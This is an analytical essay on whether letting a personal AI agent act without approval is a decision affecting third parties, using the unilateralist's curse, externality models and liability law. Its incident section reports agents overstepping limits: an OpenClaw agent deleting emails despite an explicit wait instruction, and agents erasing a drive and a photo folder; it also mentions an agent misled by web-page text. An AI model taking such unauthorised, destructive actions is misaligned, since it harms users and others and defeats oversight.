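# Whether granting autonomy to one's own AI agent is a decision with consequences for others

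## The unilateralist's curse and the choice to let an AI agent act alone

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to work toward a goal a person has set. A chatbot returns text, which its user can act on or ignore, but an agent sends the email, runs the command or moves the file itself. The person running the agent can approve each step beforehand or grant it autonomy, which means letting it act without step-by-step approval, using whatever accounts and permissions it has.

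Part of the risk of letting an AI agent act alone can fall on third parties, people whom the agent's actions affect but who neither run it nor agreed to its autonomy. An agent with an email account writes to other people, and an agent with a browser acts on websites that other people run. The choice still looks private because it concerns the user's own computer and accounts, and the user loses time if the agent makes a mess.

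Whether a user who lets an AI agent act alone is deciding for others depends on how the choice leads to harm. The harm may affect only the user, it may build up from the small contributions of many users, or one actor may be enough to bring about a result that affects everyone else. Philosophers model this last case as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can bring about an outcome for all, the actor who most overestimates its value decides, so the outcome comes about too often.

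### What the user decides

OpenClaw is a useful example because its settings make the decision explicit. It is a free, open-source personal agent, first published by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger in November 2025, and its use spread quickly in early 2026. It runs on the user's own machine, relies on an outside language model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and takes instructions through chat apps. By late March 2026, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity were all rushing to release rival or companion products, so hobbyists were no longer the only people facing this choice.

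A user first decides what the agent can access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, the web, and chat apps such as Signal, Teams or WhatsApp. It also acts on what it has stored about its user without waiting for a prompt. A careful user can run it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one) on an isolated network. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted in the article, thinks that a lot of people skip this and start it on their laptop.

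OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* describes two settings that control which commands can run on the user's real machine and which need approval. The first allows no commands, only programs on a list, or all commands. The second determines whether the software never asks for approval, asks only when a command is not on the list, or asks every time. When prompted, the user can allow the command once, allow it always, or deny it.

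Grants of autonomy also differ in how long they last. A user can turn the prompts off for one session or change the settings so that they stay off. Choosing "Always allow" makes a small permanent grant, because it adds the program to the list.

In the April 2026 text of that page, the combination of "everything" and "never ask" is "now the default host behavior". A user who changes nothing has therefore already granted the agent autonomy over the machine. This fits poorly with any theory in which people weigh an action before taking it, because some users will have made no estimate.

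Users also learn little about other people from the prompts. OpenClaw shows the command with its arguments, the folder, the agent's identifier, the path of the program and some details of the host machine and its policy. A third party appears only if the text of the command includes a name or an address.

### The model

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, start from cases such as a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne variant of HIV. Most of them think publication too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and after that the opinion of the others no longer matters. (The paper's word for the people deciding is "agents"; "actors" keeps them apart from AI agents.)

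In the model, N actors can each undertake an initiative whose true value, V*, may be positive or negative and is unknown to everyone. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error d, and the errors are independent. An actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

Suppose the initiative is in fact bad, so V* is negative. An actor gets this wrong when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, that is, when d exceeds −V*. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors (F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x), the probability of that mistake is

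p = 1 − F(−V*).

All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, p is about 15.9%, so a single actor makes the mistake about one time in six. P is about 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues put the 50% mark at four actors, which is right to within rounding.

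The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is reckless or biased. Suppose each actor's estimate of an action's value is as likely to be too low as too high, so that the average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows. The actor with the highest estimate still determines whether the action happens, and that estimate tends to rise further above the truth with every actor who joins. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who overvalued the item most. An auction winner overpays with her own money, but the whole group bears the consequences of a unilateral mistake.

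The risk also depends on how bad the initiative is. At V* = −3 and with five actors, the chance that someone goes ahead is under 1%, because an actor would have to make a very large error in judging its value. With a thousand actors, the chance is 74%. The curse is therefore mostly a problem of mildly bad, disputable ideas in small groups, but it extends to ideas that nearly everyone can see are terrible when the group is large, as it is with users of personal AI agents.

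The standard illustration of the unilateralist's curse is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. By one report he said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", along with some hunting. They multiplied, spread to the land of people who had decided against introducing them, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest.

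### What has to be true for the model to apply

The result rests on four assumptions, and giving autonomy to an AI agent can break any of them.

- One actor is enough. Austin needed nobody's help. If harm instead grows with each participant, a single user settles only a part of it, and the formula for P describes something else.
- The outcome is the same whoever acts. Rabbits from a neighbour's estate would have bred just as well. An agent that wipes its own user's files produces a different result for each user who runs one, and everyone else's files are untouched.
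- The actors aim at the common good. Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest plays no part in the mechanism. A user who turns off the prompts to save an hour a day has estimated the value to one person. If others then suffer, the explanation is the older one that economists give for pollution: the person choosing doesn't pay the full cost.
- The errors are independent. Users who have all read the same enthusiastic testimonials may all be wrong together. In the limit, where everyone shares a single error, the chance of a mistake at V* = −1 stays at 15.9% however many actors there are. Shared enthusiasm can also push every estimate upward, though, which raises p itself.

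Austin doesn't fully meet the third assumption either. A touch of home and a spot of hunting sound more like one landowner's pleasures than an estimate of what was good for Australia. His case fits the model's mechanics, because one man determined the outcome for a continent, but it fits the psychology only loosely. I expect AI agents to fit the psychology no better, but the first two assumptions determine whether a user has made a decision for everybody.

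The unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the result, but it does not require irreversibility. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a milder form remains when somebody can undo the result, because people spend resources undoing it, some damage happens before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other.

The model also applies in reverse, when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation and any one actor can block it. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if all things weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. Vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council work the same way, at least when they reflect a differing view of the common good rather than national interest. If an initiative is worth +1 instead of -1 and any of five actors can block it, the chance that at least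 one wrongly does so is again 57.8%.

### Can actors correct for it themselves?

In an auction, experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, people who could each act alone can require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher, assuming that true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution and that everyone uses the same rule. A lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it is 1.

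The reasoning behind these numbers is that an actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead. So each actor should ask what the initiative is worth assuming everyone else has considered it and declined. With four actors and V* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 49.9% to about 9%. The higher threshold also prevents some good initiatives. One worth +1 now goes ahead about 94% of the time, when before it was almost certain to.

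Game theory partly supports the view that the curse afflicts only irrational actors. Suppose an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of fifteen actors gets a private hint that is right 75% of the time. If all simply follow their hints, a bad initiative goes ahead 98.7% of the time.

The decision of an actor with a favourable hint matters only if the other fourteen do nothing. If they are following their hints, that means fourteen unfavourable hints against her one. The odds that the initiative is good are then worse than one in a million, so she should do nothing. But the others can reason the same way. If everyone does nothing whatever their hint, their inaction carries no information, and her own hint is the best guide she has. She should then follow it and act. The others should follow their hints too, but once they do, the first argument applies again.

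Each actor can reduce this risk by acting on a favourable hint only some of the time, about 15% in this example. A bad initiative then goes ahead about 43% of the time, which is far below 98.7% but still high. Acting rationally without communicating therefore weakens the curse but doesn't remove it. If the fifteen could take a majority vote, they would get it wrong less than 2% of the time. The calculation also requires the number of other actors, which someone installing an agent at home can't know. Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation is usually beyond real people.

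*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with another 847. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges; others were economic games with members of the public. In every case, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event served it.

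In *Unilateralist*, Kunal Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, a reward sits in one of two boxes. The group opens box A unless at least one player imposes box B. Each player gets a private signal that points to a box and has a stated strength, from 51 to 100, which is the percentage chance that it is right. Each player decides how strong a signal for B to require before overriding everyone else.

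Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. In the unilateralist's curse, people often impose an event that, on their own information, looks only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad surprise, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks good. The first tendency is usually stronger, although aversion to responsibility reduces it when only a few people can impose the event and they know that the stakes are high.

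Baldava fitted rough curves to the data, and they show players hardly adjusting for the size of the group. In a group of three with a small reward, players want a signal of about 76 before acting, close to the theoretical optimum of 75. In a group of fifty they want about 77, although the optimum has risen to 97. These figures are Baldava's approximations, not results of the experiments.

If this carries over to AI agents, it isn't reassuring, because agents have many users and default settings give those users no sign that the stakes are high for other people. People may also feel less solely responsible for an action their software takes, which would weaken the one restraint the experiments found, though this is a guess.

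### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for people in this position, which they call the principle of conformity. A well-meaning actor who could undertake or spoil something regardless of what the others think should become less likely to do so alone, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. Actors can comply by pooling their information and talking, by adjusting their own estimates, as with the thresholds, or by keeping their opinions but deferring in what they do ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Deference can mean following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, imagining one and acting only if it would pass. Even an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest person decides" removes the bias, because the decision then depends on one person's estimate instead of the highest of many. Biologists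 took a more sensible approach in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

It is harder to decide who should vote, and the answer matters to third parties. The obvious voters are all the actors able to undertake the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three such actors, two of them in favour, and millions of people who will be affected, almost all of whom object. A two-to-one vote among the three would satisfy the rule as stated, but that result seems wrong. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that everyone affected should have a vote, but leave the question open.

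The people who use AI agents and the people affected by them are very different groups. A poll of OpenClaw users on whether it should run without prompts would leave out people who only receive its emails. It would also lean toward enthusiasts, since people who thought the idea was bad never installed the software. The paper notes this second distortion in general terms. A single user can probably apply only a modest version of the principle, which is to follow the laws and customs that already apply where the agent will act and, where there are none, to imagine asking the people its actions would affect.

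### Is acting alone so bad?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection, which is that much of what people now count as progress began with someone who ignored the prevailing opinion. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

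"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives three replies to the objection that acting alone has done more good than harm overall. Successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. A wider electorate that included the public might have voted for the leak. And even if the objection is right about the past, the bias toward acting alone can still be real, because in societies that punished dissent heavily it may have accidentally brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

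*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that last concession its main point. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. The post argues that conformity, tribal loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still slow progress, and that a general principle of conformity would slow it further. It also argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, and that anyone urging restraint should point to the specific harm.

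Two replies in the discussion under the post seem strongest to me. One is that technology increasingly lets a single person cause irreversible global effects, so a good past record is weak evidence. The other is that the heroic cases don't fit the model, which assumes that people share a goal and differ only in their estimates. Galileo and the Church had different goals, as did Ellsberg and the officials whose conduct the Pentagon Papers exposed. When values clash, a lone actor's decision is not evidence that they happened to overestimate the value of acting.

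Both replies bear on AI agents. The common-good assumption doesn't hold for a user who just wants to save time, so the curse can't be the whole case against careless autonomy. The defence of mavericks doesn't help such a user much either. Petrov and Tubman took their risks for the sake of other people, whereas someone who switches off a prompt may be putting other people at risk for their own convenience.

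Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it often matters in practice. Institutions tend to develop around recurring problems, and many already catch the errors of overoptimistic individuals. His example is a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though dozens of rivals are running similar searches and the curse would seem to be a reason for restraint. He reasons that drug development consists largely of stages for finding side effects. Markets similarly depend on founders who are mostly wrong about their own prospects.

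On this view, the curse is a problem where no such protection exists. Armstrong names three such areas: small chances of extreme harm, fields with too little regulation, and new technologies. He says future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, is an example of all three.

A personal agent in 2026 is new, but people don't usually worry that one will cause extreme harm, and how it is regulated depends on what it does. It seems more useful to apply the test behind his drug example and ask, for each action, whether anything would catch a mistake before it hurt someone. A human reviewer may still check a software change that an agent proposes, though this takes the reviewer's time, while an email the agent sends goes straight to its recipient. When nothing later would catch an error, the remaining safeguard is the one the user sets at the start. Experts who spoke to Axios advised limiting the tools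 and data an agent can use.

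## How many users' separate choices combine into harm

A user deciding what an agent may do without asking can easily picture their own losses, such as a deleted folder or a ticket for the wrong day. Other people's losses are harder to picture, and the user often doesn't have to compensate anyone for them. An agent's expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up. The user's share of the harm is the fraction of this total that falls on the agent's own user. The rest is spillover, which economists call a negative externality.

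A user who grants an agent autonomy gains a benefit B, creates a total expected harm H and bears a share s of that harm. A self-interested user grants autonomy when B is greater than sH, but people as a whole gain only when B is greater than H. When B lies between sH and H, the user's net gain is smaller than the loss to other people.

Suppose letting an agent act alone is worth 50 to its user and causes a total expected harm of 80, of which the user bears 25%. The user expects to lose 20, for a net gain of 30. Third parties lose 60, so everyone together is 30 worse off. The user has made no error, so a more accurate estimate of the harm wouldn't change the decision. Autonomy would stop being worth it to the user only if their share of the harm exceeded 62.5%.

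This problem comes from bad incentives, whereas the unilateralist's curse comes from errors in judgment. Actors in the curse already count everyone's losses in full, and the bad outcome happens because one of them misestimates the total. Talking to others or raising the threshold for acting, as Bostrom and colleagues propose, helps people who mean well but misjudge. It does nothing about a user who knows about the 60 and doesn't mind it. Making users pay for the damage would change that user's mind, but it wouldn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because the actors in that model already weigh the damage as if it were their own.

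A user can have both faults, and they reinforce each other, because the smaller the user's share of the harm, the smaller the error needed to change the decision. Suppose the total harm is 240, the benefit is still 50 and the user's share is still 25%. The user's own expected loss is 60, so a user who knows the figures declines. A user who underestimates the total by about a fifth, at 190, expects to lose 47.5 and goes ahead. A user who bore all of the harm would go ahead only if they estimated it at less than 50.

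### Benefits to other people

Agents also benefit third parties. A customer may get an answer in a minute instead of a day, or a volunteer project may receive a working fix. If the agent that caused harm of 80 also brings other people benefits worth 40, adding the user's own gain of 50 gives a total of 50 + 40 − 80, a net gain of 10, so the user's self-interested choice is also right for everyone together.

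Self-interest can also produce too little autonomy. If an agent is worth 15 to a user who expects to lose 20, the user will refuse to grant it autonomy, even if doing so would bring other people benefits worth 70 and leave everyone together 5 better off.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the phrase "externality of action" for an agent's effects on people who had no part in delegating to it. They treat these effects as a cost, and concede that a complete account would subtract the benefits to those people. But subtracting the benefits gives only a net total. If an agent gives a customer a quick answer and sends a stranger an abusive email, the customer's gain doesn't compensate the stranger.

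### How much review a user will do

Users can also let an agent take some actions alone and review the rest. Darapaneni and colleagues write the cost per action of doing this as

T(u) = c(1 − u) + hu(1 + βu).

In this model, u is the fraction of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before errors spread, and β measures how much those errors spread. In the book's example, a purchasing agent follows misleading text on a vendor's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

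Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.8 of the cost of a review. If whoever chooses the setting bears all the harm, the cheapest setting leaves about 8% of actions unreviewed. For a user who bears only a quarter of the harm, the share of h is 0.2 of the cost of a review, and the cheapest setting is full autonomy. That user then bears half of what reviewing everything would have cost. The total cost to everyone is twice the cost of a review per action, about double what it would be with 8% of actions unreviewed.

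Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters for real agents, so the size of the jump means little. The direction is more reliable, because in this model bearing a smaller share of the harm never leads a self-interested user to review more.

### Being careful and doing less

A user can also reduce expected harm by giving the agent less to do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, and shows that a legal rule can lead people to take the right level of care without leading them to do the right amount of the activity.

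His example is drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for an accident only if they took less than due care, while under strict liability they pay for any accident they cause. Even careful driving puts pedestrians at some risk. Since careful drivers don't pay for that risk under a negligence rule, they consider only what a trip is worth to them when deciding how far to drive, and may go out on a whim. Under strict liability, they also consider the damages they expect to pay.

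In Shavell's notation, x is the level of care, y is the level of activity, a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the person doing it, and l(x) is the expected loss to victims per unit of activity. The value to everyone is

W = a(x, y) − y·l(x).

Under strict liability, the injurer maximises this sum. Under a negligence rule, the injurer takes due care and then maximises a(x, y) alone, increasing the activity until one more unit is worth nothing to them.

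The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a user has ten tasks for an agent, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and each causes third parties an expected loss of 3.5 even when done with due care. A careful user who never has to pay for those losses runs all ten tasks, for a net gain to everyone of 20. Running only the seven most valuable tasks would have raised the net gain to 24.5.

An approval prompt is a precaution, because somebody looks at the command before it runs. It also limits how much the agent does, because a person can read only so many prompts in an evening. Turning the prompts off makes each action riskier and lets the agent take many more of them. A court that asked only whether the user had taken sensible precautions would overlook the additional actions.

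Shavell finds that courts can partly make up for excessive activity by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, since the extra care makes the activity less attractive. A tax on the activity, added to the negligence rule, could correct the excess fully. He assumes that injurers could hurt too many people to make a contract with each of them. This is also true of a user whose agent can email anybody.

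Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can protect themselves. Pedestrians who expect full compensation have less reason to watch the road or limit how much they walk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm alone can make both sides choose well, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. For agents, this matters more when the victim is a website, which can limit how many requests it accepts from one visitor, than when it is someone who receives a plausible but false email and can do much less.

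### Whether the user would have to pay

The law can raise the user's share by making users compensate the people their agents harm, but this can fail in several ways. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds that negligence in UK law is hard to apply to users of AI agents because the harm must have been foreseeable. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, and so may be responsible if the email is defamatory. Stranger behaviour is harder to foresee, though the paper predicts that negligence will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

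A victim also has to find the user. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, which slows the service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. Unless someone can trace the agent, its user won't have to pay for the harm, even if the user is legally at fault.

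*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but rarely found that the people affected were notified or could challenge what the agent did. Contracts between the companies involved don't necessarily help victims, who aren't parties to them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a victim whom those contracts don't cover has a remedy only under the common law, if at all. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how such contracts would interact with negligence claims when several agents are involved.

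*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility among the agent's provider, the platform where it acts and the account holder. The account holder would be responsible for misusing the agent and for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. That might cover someone who switches off a prompt after reading a warning. It would be harder to apply to someone who installs OpenClaw and keeps the default, since that user has overridden nothing.

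Strict liability would avoid arguments about what the user foresaw. But courts generally reserve it for activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care. Most of what a personal agent does would not be dangerous enough to qualify. Where an agent's work is dangerous, the requirement that the activity be uncommon would make strict liability less likely as more people used agents for that work, even though the total harm would be growing. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that this requirement is a mistake.

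### What one user's choice determines

The user's share measures who bears the harm. How much of the outcome a user controls depends instead on how the effects of different users' agents combine. The variable gᵢ is 1 if user i grants autonomy and 0 if not.

Some harm falls entirely on the user whose choice caused it. If an agent deletes the only copy of its user's manuscript, the loss is hᵢgᵢ, where hᵢ is the harm that autonomy causes user i, and nobody else's choice affects it. Many users may misjudge the risk and lose their work, but even the least cautious of them doesn't make another's loss more likely.

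Additive harm is the sum of what each user's agent does to other people:

H = Σ hᵢgᵢ.

If a hundred thousand agents each send one unwanted email a day, one user who stops only reduces the total to 99,999. Even a careless user whose agent sends a thousand, far more than anyone else's, adds only about 1% to the total. Each user also has little reason to stop, because when N users suffer equally from the nuisance, each bears only 1/N of what their own agent causes. That share is 25% with four users and almost nothing with a million.

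Errors of judgment matter less here than in the unilateralist's curse, because the total harm depends on the average error rather than the most extreme one. For an initiative with a true value of −1, each well-meaning actor had a 15.9% chance of wrongly going ahead. If the harm is additive and everyone can do the same amount of it, the expected harm is 15.9% of what they could do together, whether there are ten actors or a million.

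### When one user is enough

A common outcome happens if anyone brings it about, and further contributions add nothing. If the damage is D, then

H = D × max(gᵢ).

If granting autonomy were certain to bring the outcome about, the least cautious user would decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was probably known to only four governments until the late 1970s. Each had decided against revealing it, but staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

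Economists similarly distinguish public goods, which everyone can enjoy once somebody provides them, by how people's contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, restates the formula for goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution, X = min xᵢ. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the possibilities with a city under attack. If a wall's strength depends on all the work that goes into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder, which is the weakest-link case. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the hardest-working builder, which is the best-shot case, X = max xᵢ.

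A shared outcome is best-shot if the contribution is going ahead and weakest-link if it is restraint. The research on weakest-link goods is fairly encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would rely on others' efforts least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot cases, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. In a weakest-link case, nobody can make up for a person who slacks off, and that person also suffers from the result. Varian finds that when everyone has the same costs and benefits, a weakest-link system is exactly as reliable as it should be, however many people it depends on.

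This doesn't carry over easily to the users of AI agents, because the burden of being careful and the benefit from it vary from user to user. In Varian's model, the person who benefits least from reliability, relative to how burdensome they find the effort, sets the level of reliability for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome or values safety very little, such as a user who bears almost none of the harm. The curse is a further problem because even people with identical interests can have different beliefs.

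Strict liability worked well for the drivers, but Varian shows that it isn't generally enough in a weakest-link system. Everyone's care matters in such a system, but someone who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. A court would have to set a standard of care and make whoever fell short of it pay.

### Small risks in large numbers

Someone who switches off approval prompts hasn't usually decided to bring about a common outcome. The user has accepted a small chance that the agent will do so. Let qᵢ be the chance that user i's agent causes a particular common outcome within a year. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

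P = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all users together. This is accumulated risk. As an illustration, with a million users at one in ten million each, P is about 9.5%. If nothing changes for ten years, it reaches about 63%.

The formula resembles the one for the unilateralist's curse, but here harm can occur without anyone making a mistake, because the risk q remains even if every user estimates it perfectly. No single user determines the result either, since one user who withholds autonomy from their agent lowers P by about one in eleven million.

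Every user may be right to grant autonomy even if the combined chance of disaster is 9.5%. Suppose that the disaster would do 5 million units of harm and that autonomy is worth 1 unit to each user. Each user adds less than 0.5 units to the expected harm, so even a perfectly altruistic user would grant autonomy. Together, the million users gain 1 million units, against an expected loss of about 476,000.

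Suppose that 1% of the million users are a hundred times riskier than the rest, at one in 100,000 each. P rises to about 18%, and half of the expected events come from that 1%, although no single one of them decides the outcome. Each of these ten thousand users adds about 41 to the expected loss, so they should not grant autonomy unless it is worth more than that to them. If they all held back, P would fall to about 9.4%. Some may not know that they belong to this group, since weak security or broad permissions could put them in it.

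### Agents that fail together

Agents that run on the same model may fail together, because an input that misleads one may mislead the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers it likely that many agents will run on a small number of similar models and so share security weaknesses and biases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that adding backup agents gives less protection than it seems to if they can all fail on the same input.

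Shared failures change how risk accumulates across users. Suppose that each of a million users still has a risk of one in ten million, but their agents always fail together. The chance of any failure drops from 9.5%, the figure for independent failures, to one in ten million, and any failure involves all million agents at once. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases. If half of each user's risk comes from a shared fault and half from independent ones, the chance of any failure is about 4.9%.

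Agents failing at the same time can be better or worse than agents failing separately, depending on the type of harm. If one agent's failure is enough to cause an outcome that everyone shares, further failures add no harm, so it is better for failures to coincide, provided each agent's risk of failing stays the same. If the harms simply add up, the expected total is the same either way. But a company that could handle a few agents' mistakes each day might not cope with a million in an hour.

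Shared faults also make past experience less informative. A year without trouble across a million agents is strong evidence that q is small if the agents fail independently, but much weaker evidence if they all share a fault and nobody has yet sent them the input that triggers it.

Agents that run on models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random guessing. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since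 otherwise unrelated models could pick the same wrong answer because it is nearly right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although their training data may have included some of the answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. These studies tested models' answers, but an agent's actions also depend on its tools, permissions and settings. A shared setting can also cause many agents to fail, for example when thousands of people keep a default that lets their agents act without approval.

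A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests how shared errors could affect third parties. Up to twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would also have agreed about them. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the others may make the same mistake, so applying elsewhere offers less protection.

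Shared models and settings also make some precautions much more effective. A company can lower the risk from a very large number of agents at once by fixing a fault in a popular model, or by making agents ask before acting unless their users choose otherwise, while a single user who becomes more careful barely changes the total risk.

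## Deleted inboxes, family photographs and company databases

Deletion seems the most private harm an AI agent can do, because the user owned the files, gave the agent access to them, and now has to manage without them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about delegation in general. It draws on Reddit users' own accounts of how agents failed them, partly on the ground that the people who delegate also "bear the consequences".

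If agents could damage only their users' own property, there would be a simple argument that granting them autonomy is nobody else's business. People may take risks with what belongs to them. A novelist can keep the only copy of a manuscript in a damp cellar, or burn it, without wronging anyone. By the same argument, nobody else could object if a user switched off an agent's approval prompts.

The argument holds only if the agent can damage nothing but the user's property. That was more or less true in the first two of the six incidents below, and clearly false in the last two.

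### An inbox and a hard drive

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails it was only supposed to sort. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". When the commands she sent from her phone failed to stop it, she ran to the Mac mini where the agent was working.

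Reports differ on how much email Yue lost. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that Yue lost her whole inbox. Goldman doesn't say whether Yue recovered any of it.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well, before connecting it to her larger, real one. There it lost her original instruction. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) attributes this to the agent's memory system. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so agents often condense earlier text and can lose an instruction in the process. A small test inbox may never contain enough text to make the agent do this.

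Short trials can also mislead because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, such a system completes five steps without a mistake 77% of the time, but twenty steps only 36% of the time.

The argument from property fits Yue's case well. She chose to connect her inbox and later called it a "rookie mistake." TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* describes the damage as professional inconvenience and digital cleanup. Some people may have waited longer for a reply, but correspondents don't usually have a right to one. Someone who deletes all their email unread disappoints the senders but takes nothing that belongs to them. But if a lawyer's inbox held the only copies of clients'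 documents, deleting it would cause the clients to lose something the lawyer owed them.

The argument is about risk, so it applies even though Yue had forbidden the deletion. People can accept a risk without approving the result. Someone who lends a car to an unreliable driver accepts some chance of a crash without agreeing to one.

A developer from Greece, known on Reddit as Deep-Hyena492, had given his agent much more freedom. In late 2025 he was building a simple app for selecting images with Antigravity, Google's AI development tool. According to Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive*, he had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands and change files without asking. He wanted it to clear the app's cache, but it ran a command that erased his entire D drive. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes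 the loss as permanent.

Both accounts come from the users. The developer posted screenshots and an eleven-minute video to support his, but Windows Central still treats the cause as an allegation. If he is right, his case fits the argument from property even better than Yue's, since he chose to go without the prompts and lost only his own files. He may have a complaint against Google, which advertised the tool as "built for user trust", but that complaint would be about a product and wouldn't make his choice a decision for anyone else.

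### The photographs on his wife's computer

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. Davidov gave the agent permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, but it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs.

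According to the agent's explanation, which Davidov posted in a screenshot, a script had removed a folder that should have been empty but was actually the existing photo folder. The script used a command that skips the Trash. Davidov tried Apple's backup software and ordinary disk recovery without success. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the photographs began to come back. Few people open their old photographs every month, so a family that noticed the loss after the 30 days might have lost them permanently.

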